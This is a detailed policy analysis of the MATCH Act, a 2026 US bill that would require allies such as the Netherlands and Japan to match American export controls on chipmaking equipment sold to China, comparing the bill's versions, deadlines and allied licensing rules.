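# Requiring allies to match American export controls on chipmaking equipment

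## Chipmaking machines, who sells them, and where allied controls differ

The MATCH Act (the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is a bill in the United States Congress that would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China as tightly as the United States does. If they do not, it would apply American rules to their machines. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. The main foreign company in the dispute is ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. It sells to the Chinese factories the bill targets, including those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was working to stop the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands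 Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill's sponsors were meanwhile trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. On 3 December 2026 the German investor page *ASML Aktie* (2026) gave mid-December as the likely time of a vote.

### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it layer by layer. A deposition machine lays down a film, often only a few dozen atoms thick. The fab spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film, and a lithography machine (a scanner) projects a pattern of light onto the coating. A chemical bath then washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the coating is gone. Inspection and measuring machines look for defects and check that each layer is aligned with the one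 below. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a scanner can print. Immersion DUV scanners pass deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) through a film of water, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, one generation newer, use light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it has supplied none to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

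Chinese fabs get round this by exposing the same layer several times. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives the resolution of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, as 38 nanometres. At that resolution, the narrowest line and the gap beside it are each 38 nanometres wide, so the finest lines repeat every 76 nanometres. The densest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip repeats about every 40 nanometres (the 7 is a trade name for a generation of chips and no longer refers to a measurable length). The fab therefore prints every second line, then prints the others in the gaps, which halves the spacing to 38 nanometres. Further passes can make it finer still.

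Each extra pass adds time and needs its own etching, and often its own deposition, and a slight misalignment between passes ruins chips. Huawei's Ascend processors, which are central to China's artificial intelligence effort, were made this way, according to IO+. It is disputed how advanced a chip the method can make. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report from a bipartisan investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says ASML's best immersion scanners can reach the 5-nanometre generation and in some cases the 3-nanometre one. ASML told the committee that this would also require advanced deposition and etching machines, and that the share of working chips would probably be too low to be profitable. A fab that uses older scanners relies more on its other machines, so a rule about scanners alone covers only part of the method.

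### Who makes them

Five companies took $97.5 billion of the $117.1 billion world market for chipmaking equipment in 2024, or about 83%. Three are American: Applied Materials, which sells most kinds of equipment except lithography; Lam Research, which is strong in etching, deposition and cleaning; and KLA, which specialises in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching, deposition and cleaning. The fifth, ASML, has roughly 83% of the lithography market by the House Select Committee on the CCP's estimate. Japan's Canon and Nikon have most of the rest and are strongest in equipment for older chip generations, though Nikon also sells an immersion scanner, the NSR-S631E, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* groups with ASML's newer models.

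Chinese makers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, but mainly outside lithography, the most important category. According to Tom's Hardware, an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company SMEE had still not been confirmed in production use in spring 2026. SMIC was testing a prototype from another Chinese firm, Yuliangsheng, in 2025. Scanners are also hard to copy piece by piece. Even ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them.

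The toolmakers also depend on China. It accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML's share fell to 29.1% in 2025, and the company forecasts about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang.

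### Licences, lists and the reach of a control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. Requiring a licence does not by itself block a sale, because officials can still approve the application. They may judge each case separately, start from a presumption of denial that the applicant can overcome, or follow a policy of denial and refuse. Dutch exporters can also file a trial application, called a *sondage*, on the same form that Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs service, provides for actual applications.

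In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licences. It keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods under American jurisdiction generally needs a licence. Listing makes trade harder but doesn't end it. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, for example, but set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one of the five makers filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without action and had yet to decide 32. The House Select Committee on the CCP concedes that the approved items were very likely not the advanced ones.

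Controls also differ in which buyers they cover. A countrywide control requires a licence to sell a machine to any buyer in China, while a facility control requires one only for certain companies or factories. BIS uses both. It applies countrywide controls to more than three dozen types of equipment, all of which are needed only for advanced production. For machines used to make both older and advanced chips, it requires a licence only if the buyer is a restricted company or a fab that makes advanced chips (for processors, the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer).

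The NXT:1980i fell into that second class. Chinese orders for ASML's newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, dropped to zero after the Dutch government restricted them in late 2023. Orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for fabs making older chips. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022 and 70% in 2024. It is physically possible to print 7-nanometre chips with a 1980i in an older fab, or to move the machine to a fab that makes them.

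### What each country restricts

The table compares American, Dutch and Japanese controls. The Dutch column draws on Dutch government orders and announcements and on a statement from ASML. The American and Japanese columns follow the House Select Committee on the CCP's account of October 2025, except for one cell on Japanese servicing, which comes from ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* According to ChinaTalk, American rules had not changed substantively since December 2024, so the American column should still be accurate. The Japanese column is the least certain, because the committee describes Japan's rules in general terms and names no scanner models.

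| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Countrywide control | Licence requirement; ASML reported no sales to China in 2022–2024 | No Japanese maker |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | Countrywide control | Licence for every destination outside the EU, since September 2023 | Countrywide controls on certain advanced equipment, similar to the American ones |
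| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i, 1980i) | Facility control | Licence for every destination outside the EU, since 7 September 2024; case by case | No specific rule in the committee's account |
| Etching, deposition, inspection and other machines | Countrywide for types that only advanced production needs; facility control for many others | Licence for a limited set, including some measuring and inspection machines since 1 April 2025; case by case | Countrywide for certain advanced types; some controls by buyer |
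| Components | Some countrywide; all items under American jurisdiction if the buyer is on the Entity List | Only what the Dutch order names; no blanket rule for restricted companies | No blanket rule for restricted companies |
| Servicing of installed machines | Americans need a licence to support restricted companies that make advanced chips | Licence for software and technology that the order names; no general bar on service work | Companies may service machines in Chinese fabs |

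For older scanners, the Dutch rule is wider on paper than the American one. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced a licence requirement for exports to any buyer outside the European Union, and ASML (2024) confirmed that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the 1970i and 1980i. But the Dutch government stressed that this was "not an export ban", and repeated this in the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) when it added measuring and inspection machines. The Dutch and American systems may therefore differ less in what they list than in how they decide applications, but neither announcement gives the number of approvals.

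Sales figures are only weak evidence of how The Hague has used the new Dutch licence requirement. Orders for the 1980i jumped in 2024, but most of that year had passed before the requirement began. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now running in Chinese fabs. Purchases on that scale suggest the requirement did not close the market, although the total does not separate immersion scanners from simpler ones.

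The gap is clearer for other equipment. The committee found that no ally had matched the American practice of controlling all equipment and services for restricted companies. The United States could in principle cover many machines made in allied countries through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. But the United States exempts 33 countries from the rule on chipmaking equipment, including the Netherlands and Japan, which adopted their own controls after American diplomacy.

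### The servicing gap

Scanners and etchers need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns, as ChinaTalk describes. American engineers need a BIS license to do this work for restricted companies that make advanced chips, even on machines that the fab bought legally years ago. Dutch and Japanese companies continue to service these fabs' machines.

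The Dutch rules may restrict some of this servicing, although ChinaTalk states without qualification that both allied governments allow it, even on machines they would no longer let a company sell. The original Dutch order requires a licence for the listed machines and for technology necessary to develop, produce or use them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). The version published in the government gazette on 24 November 2025, Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), still lists software and technology alongside equipment. A software update or confidential manual sent from the Netherlands may therefore need a licence, but an engineer in Shanghai who replaces a worn part with one from local stock probably does not. Much of the work is done locally like this, since both companies recruit their field engineers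 in China and subcontractors are common.

American law already covers some of ASML's service business because part of it runs through the United States. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China together with SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. Shipments from the Netherlands generally didn't need BIS approval.

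ChinaTalk suggests that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That cannot be right for ASML, because *ASML Aktie* attributes about that share to the company's services worldwide. IO+ puts the usual estimate for ASML's services in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

### Backfilling, and what the sales figures measure

Backfilling means selling to a customer what a competitor's government has forbidden the competitor to sell. If BIS stops Lam from shipping an etching machine to SMIC and Tokyo Electron ships one instead, Lam loses the sale with little effect on SMIC. Supporters of the bill say this happens often. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), the press release that launched the House version, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation,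 a think tank, accusing foreign suppliers of using gaps in export controls to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

The five makers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to state-owned Chinese firms in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP announced on 7 October 2025. The state-owned share of the five companies' Chinese revenue rose from 42% to 69%. The full report puts total Chinese spending with the five at $38 billion in 2024. These figures imply that sales to all other Chinese buyers fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion, so state-owned firms accounted for all of the growth.

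But this total does not measure backfilling, because three of the five sellers are American and their sales are not separated from those of ASML and Tokyo Electron. State ownership, which means that the Chinese government ultimately holds at least 50.1% of a company, does not itself bar the company from buying American equipment. Some of the makers also gave the committee another explanation for the surge. They said that customers elsewhere cut their orders in 2023, so they shipped China the machines it had been waiting for since 2021 and 2022.

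A second set of figures counts sales to companies that were already on an American restricted list at the time of sale. In 2024 ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion of equipment, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the three American makers together $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron on this measure had more than tripled since 2022. Part of that rise came from additions to the lists. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large customer of all five makers, was added to the Entity List in December 2022, so the same purchase from ASML would count as unrestricted in most of 2022 and as restricted in 2023.

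The American half of the comparison is even weaker, because the House Select Committee on the CCP's report contradicts itself. In the main text, the three American makers' sales to already restricted companies fall by 56% between 2022 and 2024, but in a footnote to the same passage they grow by 16%. Lam's figures suggest another way around the lists. As its sales to restricted companies fell by $900 million in 2023–2024, its sales to Chinese companies that the American government had not yet listed, but soon would, rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was standing in for the first, which would mean that an American company was replacing sales that American rules had blocked.

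Tokyo Electron, the direct rival of the American makers, must account for most of whatever allied backfilling occurred. Its $1.23 billion is a rough ceiling on that backfilling for 2024, excluding ASML's smaller product lines and the allied makers that the committee did not study. Most of ASML's larger sum was not backfilling, because no American company makes a rival scanner and so none lost those sales. The complaint about unfair competition therefore applies mainly to Japanese etching, deposition and cleaning machines, while the complaint that China is acquiring the means to make advanced chips applies most strongly to Dutch scanners.

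## What the MATCH Act would order officials to do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS writes its rules, states that export controls work best when several countries impose them (50 U.S.C. 4811). It already directs the president to seek other governments' cooperation in keeping their controls consistent with American ones (50 U.S.C. 4812). But it sets no deadline for allies to agree and no consequence if they refuse, and the MATCH Act would add both. Under the 2018 law, Washington obtained Dutch and Japanese controls on the most advanced machines, but not a general halt to servicing.

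The bill's sponsors give a security reason and a commercial one. Representative Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, said China was exploiting American and allied equipment "to modernize its military and pursue global AI dominance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the bill would "create a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Close China Semiconductor Loopholes*. The bill would require BIS to keep its present countrywide controls on American equipment and extend them to anything else officials add to the list, so Washington could not instead level the field by letting Lam and Applied Materials sell more to China.

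### Three versions of the bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170. Comparisons with the introduced text use the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft dated 27 March with no bill number. Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic cosponsor, posted the draft on her House website. The official print may differ slightly.

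Baumgartner then rewrote the whole bill. His replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is dated 20 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it as its working text on 22 April and approved the bill 36 to 8, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee adopted Baumgartner's amendment to his own substitute by voice vote, so the approved bill may differ from the 20 April text on some points.

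Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, filed their version on 13 July 2026 as amendment 6585 to S. 4784, the Senate's NDAA. The Congressional Record (2026) records that the amendment "was ordered to lie on the table", the routine phrase for an amendment that senators have filed but not taken up.

| | Introduced text (draft of 27 March 2026) | House substitute (20 April 2026) | Senate amendment 6585 (13 July 2026) |
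|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of machines and factories | 60 days after enactment | 90 days | 60 days |
| Negotiation with allies | Officials "shall" engage | Officials "shall" engage | Officials "should" encourage |
| Progress report to Congress | Briefing at 90 days | Written report at 120 days | Briefing at 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Extra time | One waiver, up to 90 days | One waiver, up to 60 days | One waiver, up to 90 days; one deferral, up to 30 days |
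| Trigger for extending American controls | Officials do not certify that all supplier allies have matched | Same as introduced | Officials certify that an ally has not matched, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that delay would materially undermine national security |
| Equipment | Everything already under a countrywide licence requirement; all immersion DUV scanners; three other named types | Everything for which the US or an ally already presumes denial countrywide; types under set American classification numbers | Types that officials identify and list |
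| Companies and factories | Fabs making advanced chips; SMIC, YMTC, ChangXin Memory (CXMT), Huawei, Hua Hong and their affiliates and partners; toolmakers based in China | Fabs making advanced chips; SMIC, YMTC and CXMT if already restricted; toolmakers based in China | Factories that officials identify and list |
| Exports to those factories: rule sought from allies | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
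| Servicing there: rule sought from allies | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

In American statutes, "shall" imposes a duty, "may" gives permission, and "should" only recommends. The House texts assign most duties jointly to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. Amendment 6585 leaves out the Secretaries of Energy and Defense.

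### Listing the machines and factories

Officials would first draw up two lists, one of machines and one of factories, and would update them every year. Under both House texts, a machine belongs on the first list if no "country of concern" produces it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Cuba in the introduced text. The Secretary of State may add others from an existing American list.

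The introduced text applies this test as of the day of enactment, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not take a machine off the list. The substitute drops that wording, so officials could find that the test no longer applied if SMEE began making scanners as good as ASML's. Some types would stay on the list regardless, because both House texts also set a minimum.

In the introduced text, that minimum includes all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a scanner lines up one layer with the layer below. This wording would move ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i from the present facility control to a countrywide one. The introduced text also lists cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition machines, and the etching and deposition machines that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used to stack chips.

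The House substitute removes the named equipment types and uses American classification numbers instead. Tom's Hardware reported in April that an amendment had dropped cryogenic etching, leaving immersion scanners as the only equipment under a countrywide prohibition. The substitute is broader than that, covering at a minimum all equipment in categories 3B001 and 3B002, and everything for which the United States or a supplier ally already presumes denial of licenses across a country of concern. It also includes a lithography entry, 3B993.f.1, with one technical parameter deleted. The deletion appears to serve the same purpose as the overlay language in the introduced bill. Officials could still put cryogenic etching machines back on the list if they found that no comparable Chinese product exists.

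The substitute would require officials to assess electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer in place), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and certain parts of radio-frequency power systems. To leave any of these components off the list, officials would have to explain their method and certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the item qualifies. One contrary intelligence report could make certification impossible, so officials would find it easier to list the component.

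The list of factories changed more between the two House texts. Both cover any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, and both exempt existing fabs that belong to companies based elsewhere, such as the South Korean memory makers' plants in China. The introduced text adds every facility that SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei or the contract chipmaker Hua Hong owns, controls or has ever owned. It also adds Chinese toolmakers and any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms. That part of the definition has no geographical limit, so read literally, it could cover a factory in Europe whose owner does joint research with a Chinese toolmaker.

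According to Broadband Breakfast, supporters wanted the rule to cover whole companies because machines can be moved between fabs. But the substitute drops Huawei, Hua Hong and the clause about partners, and it covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT only to the extent that American rules on buyers or uses already restricted them on 1 January 2026. A Huawei fab would still be covered if it made advanced chips. Hua Hong still couldn't buy an immersion scanner for any of its fabs in China, because of the countrywide control, but it could keep buying ordinary machines, parts and service for its older fabs.

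### Negotiating and reporting

The introduced text orders officials to "prioritize" talks with allies and to begin them on enactment. The substitute keeps the order to begin at once. Amendment 6585 says only that officials "should continue to prioritize and encourage" allied controls, which adds little to current law. Officials still have some reason to follow this recommendation, because they must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy before they can trigger the amendment's extension of controls.

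American negotiators would ask each ally to impose countrywide controls on the listed machines, or rules with the same practical effect, and to require a licence for shipping anything to the listed factories and for servicing there. Both House texts define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, software updates, staff training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance", whether done in person or remotely. A Dutch engineer who advised a listed Chinese fab over a video call would therefore need a licence.

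Every version of the bill would require the Dutch government to change how it decides export licence applications, as well as which equipment it lists. It now judges applications for at least the older immersion scanners case by case. The bill as introduced would require it to refuse them, while the substitute and the amendment would require it to start from a presumption of refusal.

The substitute looks much softer on servicing because it seeks only a licence requirement, but its wording is ambiguous. Officials must certify in their annual report that servicing needs an American or allied licence and that applications "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that the Americans and the allies apply the same standard as each other, or it could refer to the item just before it, which sets a presumption of denial for exports. On the second reading, ASML would have to overcome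 a presumption of denial each time it wanted to repair a scanner at SMIC.

The early reports to Congress would show how the talks were going. Both House texts also require officials to assess what incentives might persuade allies to agree, though neither provides money for them. Amendment 6585 drops that assessment and lets officials submit the lists and annual reports confidentially, in which case the committees must keep them from the public. The government would announce in the Federal Register, its official gazette, that it had sent Congress the lists, but it would not have to publish them. A toolmaker might know that a list existed but have to wait for the regulations to find out whether its machines were on it.

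### Certifying and extending controls

When the allies' deadline arrives, the House texts require officials to publish regulations that bring American controls into line with the new lists, whatever the allies have done. Officials must also either certify that all supplier allies have put matching controls into effect or send Congress a list of those that have not. If they do not certify this, they "shall" extend American controls to exports from the countries on that list.

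Under both House texts, the certificate is all or nothing, so officials could not sign it if Japan matched the American controls and the Netherlands did not. The extended controls would then apply to Dutch exports but not Japanese ones. The substitute would also apply them to exports from China and the other countries of concern, which could cover a machine that a Chinese buyer resells abroad from its stock.

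Under both House texts, officials must extend American controls once the deadline passes without matching controls. They do not have to consider whether further talks might succeed or whether delay would do any harm. The relevant paragraph in both is headed "Exhaustion of diplomatic recourse," but it contains no test of whether diplomacy has been exhausted.

Amendment 6585 requires a separate decision for each country and attaches conditions. By day 150 officials must certify either that an ally has put the controls into effect or that three things are true: the ally has not adopted them, officials have "prioritized and exhausted available diplomatic channels", and continued delay "would materially undermine" American national security. The extension follows only from the second certification. If the Dutch were still negotiating in earnest on day 150 and had adopted nothing, officials could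 not truthfully certify that the Netherlands had matched the controls, and they might not be able to certify that diplomacy was exhausted. The amendment allows them more time in such a case but provides no third option for certification.

Once officials have signed the certificate, the amendment is stricter about timing than the House texts, because it requires them to issue the regulations no later than the day they submit it. The House texts set a date for the certificate or list and for the rules on American equipment, but none for the regulations that extend controls to allies. Slow rulemaking could therefore delay the effect on ASML past the deadline even if officials met every date in the bill.

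In all three versions, extension means countrywide controls on the ally's listed machines, a licence requirement for servicing, and a ban on shipments to the listed factories. The ban stayed in place when the rest of the bill was softened. Under the substitute, an ally that matches the American controls may apply a presumption of denial to listed factories and still approve an exceptional sale. If it does not match them, American law would prohibit that sale, which gives the Netherlands and Japan a reason to write the rules themselves.

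Commerce would extend the controls by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign machines or by restricting the use of American parts in them. The substitute would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of the affected toolmakers, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. Amendment 6585 would allow but not require BIS to send such letters.

### Buying more time

Every version lets officials grant a waiver once, subject to conditions. The House texts require them to certify that the delay serves American national security despite the risk that Chinese buyers will use it to stockpile machines, and that at least one ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must also agree. Amendment 6585 requires approval only from Commerce and State, and it accepts steps towards controls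 with the same practical effect as the American ones. It also allows a 30-day deferral if an ally has promised to adopt matching controls or officials expect it to do so.

The substitute's waiver postpones only the deadline for certifying that the allies have matched. BIS would still have to publish its updated rules for American equipment on day 240, so Lam could face them up to two months before Tokyo Electron faced matching ones. But another clause says that nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that an ally's rules do not match in practical effect. Baumgartner probably meant it to protect American toolmakers from stricter rules than their competitors face. Taken literally, it might also excuse BIS from tightening American rules while any ally holds out, which is hard to reconcile with the day-240 deadline.

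### Lifting, reimposing and expiry

An ally that complied late would have no right to relief, because under all three versions officials "may" lift or modify the extended controls once the ally has matched, but don't have to. Before doing either, the substitute requires officials to send Congress their evidence and a plan for monitoring the ally afterwards.

If the ally later weakens its rules, the bill's wording changes from "may" to "shall", and officials must notify Congress and reimpose the controls within 60 days of determining that the ally has "materially weakened, suspended, or revoked" its own. No version sets a deadline for making that determination. The substitute adds that an ally can weaken a control through the way it administers licences, as the Dutch government would if it kept its regulation unchanged but began to approve most applications. Both House texts also mistakenly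 refer to reimposing controls under the paragraph on certification, when the controls come from the next paragraph.

Both House versions of the bill would expire five years after enactment. ChinaTalk says the bill would make America's chip controls "almost immutable" because no president could reverse them alone, which is roughly right for those five years. After that, BIS could probably keep the same regulations under its general authority, but it would no longer have to, and a president could relax them without a new law.

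### A calendar for enactment on 20 December 2026

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the dates would fall as follows.

| Step | Introduced text | House substitute | Amendment 6585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of machines and factories | 18 February 2027 | 20 March 2027 | 18 February 2027 |
| Briefing or report on the talks | 20 March 2027 | 19 April 2027 | 20 March 2027 |
| Rules for American equipment; certification on allies | 19 May 2027 | 17 August 2027 | 19 May 2027 |
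| First annual report | 18 June 2027 | 18 June 2027 | 18 June 2027 |
| Certification on allies, with the longest waiver | 17 August 2027 | 16 October 2027 | 17 August 2027 |

The substitute gives allies the same date without a waiver that the introduced text would give them with one. Under amendment 6585, a 30-day deferral alone would move the effective date of the extended controls to 18 June. The wording also seems to let officials use the waiver and then the deferral, which would move the date to 16 September. Both House texts would expire on 20 December 2031.

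In the annual report required by the substitute, officials must certify that exports of every listed machine to a country of concern need an American or allied licence and face a presumption of denial. The report would be due on 18 June, two months before the allies' deadline, so the certification would be true only if every ally had matched the American controls early. This is probably because Baumgartner's rewrite moved the allies' deadline from 150 days to 240 but left the report's at 180. The other two versions have the same problem if officials use the full waiver.

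By then a different Congress would be receiving the reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The change would not necessarily weaken oversight of the deadlines, since the House bill has at least five Democratic cosponsors and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cosponsored the companion bill that Ricketts and Kim introduced there on 8 April.

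### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The bill did not go straight to the full House after the House committee's vote in April. By mid-July its supporters were trying to attach it to the NDAA together with two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

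The House and Senate write separate defence bills and then negotiate a common text. As of 15 October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senators file many amendments that never come to a vote, so the filing of amendment 6585 does not show that the Senate bill contained the MATCH Act.

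During the final negotiations, House and Senate leaders approved attaching all three bills. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this account to people familiar with the private talks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report of the same day that Scott had signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time. Neither account says whether either chamber's own defence bill had already contained the MATCH Act.

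In November, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset added to criticism from both parties of how the administration had policed chip sales. Lau and colleagues connect the scandal to the push for stricter controls in the defence bill. It concerned finished AI chips, not chipmaking equipment, but the MATCH Act was being considered alongside the bills on those chips.

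The MATCH Act was not yet law on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet published the final defence package, which Eastland's sources expected within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a provision in the final text has a good chance of becoming law. But provisions can be removed before the text is final. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act, a bill on AI chip exports, removed from the defence package. The administration usually lobbies for its last changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions, but Eastland reports no White House request to narrow the MATCH Act.

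The sources told Eastland that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". The one change they described to the MATCH Act would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines with American permission, which earlier provisions would have barred them from doing. That resembles the House substitute more than the introduced text, though amendment 6585 also stops short of a ban. Eastland describes a negotiation period followed by an order to impose controls abroad, but doesn't say how long the period would last or whether officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed.

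## When an ally's controls count as matching

An allied government could avoid an extension of American controls by adopting either the controls that the MATCH Act describes or different ones "having the same practical effect". No version of the bill defines that phrase.

The House substitute of 20 April 2026 is the most useful guide to what counts as matching, because the version under negotiation in early December seems to resemble it. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, allies would have eight months to comply, which is closer to the substitute's 240 days than to the 150 days in the Senate texts.

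### What an ally must have in force

Under the substitute from the U.S. House of Representatives, officials may certify an ally only if it has two sets of controls in force. The first covers the listed machines. The ally must require a licence to send them anywhere in China, with a presumption of refusal, and a licence to service them there. The second covers the listed factories, where the ally must apply the same presumption to "all applicable items", which include any foreign product with a trace of controlled American content and most products that contain a chip. For either set, officials may accept other controls with the same practical effect.

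The certificate has two drafting gaps. First, it omits the words that limit the second set of controls to listed factories, so read literally it requires a licence for every applicable item sent anywhere. Baumgartner restored those words in June when he offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Second, in both texts the certificate covers only the servicing of listed machines, although American negotiators must ask allies to license the servicing of everything in a listed factory. An ally could therefore qualify for the certificate while its engineers continued to repair unlisted machines in an advanced SMIC fab.

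An ally's rules don't have to be identical to American ones, and often they couldn't be. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that allies can generally impose some controls on chips and equipment but often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. A government without a blacklist could get the same practical effect by refusing every licence for a factory on the Entity List. The Dutch government could get that effect for scanners without changing its regulation, by starting to refuse almost every Chinese application.

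An ally might instead pursue the same purpose by other means. The Netherlands, for example, might share intelligence on Chinese buyers or make Chinese fabs accept inspections as a condition of sale. Either measure might slow the production of advanced chips, but the machines would still arrive. Such measures could count only if "effect" refers to the chips a factory produces rather than the machines that reach it. The wording suggests that it refers to the machines, because the phrase is an alternative to a control over "all" listed machines.

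Supporters of the bill also have a reason to prefer that reading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that if one supplier leaves the market and another expands to fill the gap, the controls are only as strong as the weakest of them. An ally that slowed Chinese production in some other way would still leave the gap open. The foundation adds that even similar controls fail if they come late, because Chinese firms stockpile in the meantime. But the test covers only the controls in force on the day, not what an ally's companies shipped before then.

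The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced by Ricketts and Kim as S. 4281, could have defined matching controls more exactly. It carefully defines when a Chinese machine is comparable to the market leader's, which is when chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be indifferent between the two or would prefer the Chinese one, considering cost, throughput, reliability and precision. A similar definition for export controls might count an ally's controls as matching if a Chinese fab would not care whether its application went to the U.S. or the Dutch government.

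### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under both House texts, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State jointly certify whether an ally's controls match, and the ally has no formal say in the decision. Baumgartner's June amendment would make them consult allies about which machines and factories to list, but not about whether an ally's controls match.

The substitute requires no evidence with the certificate, but it does require evidence, and a plan for monitoring the ally, when officials lift controls they have already extended. An ally that complies late therefore faces a higher standard of proof than one that complies on time. Companies may give officials information in confidence, so Lam could report an order it lost to Tokyo Electron. Under the June amendment, officials could also keep the certificate confidential, but apparently not the list of allies that have failed, so outsiders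 would find it harder to check a favourable judgement than an unfavourable one.

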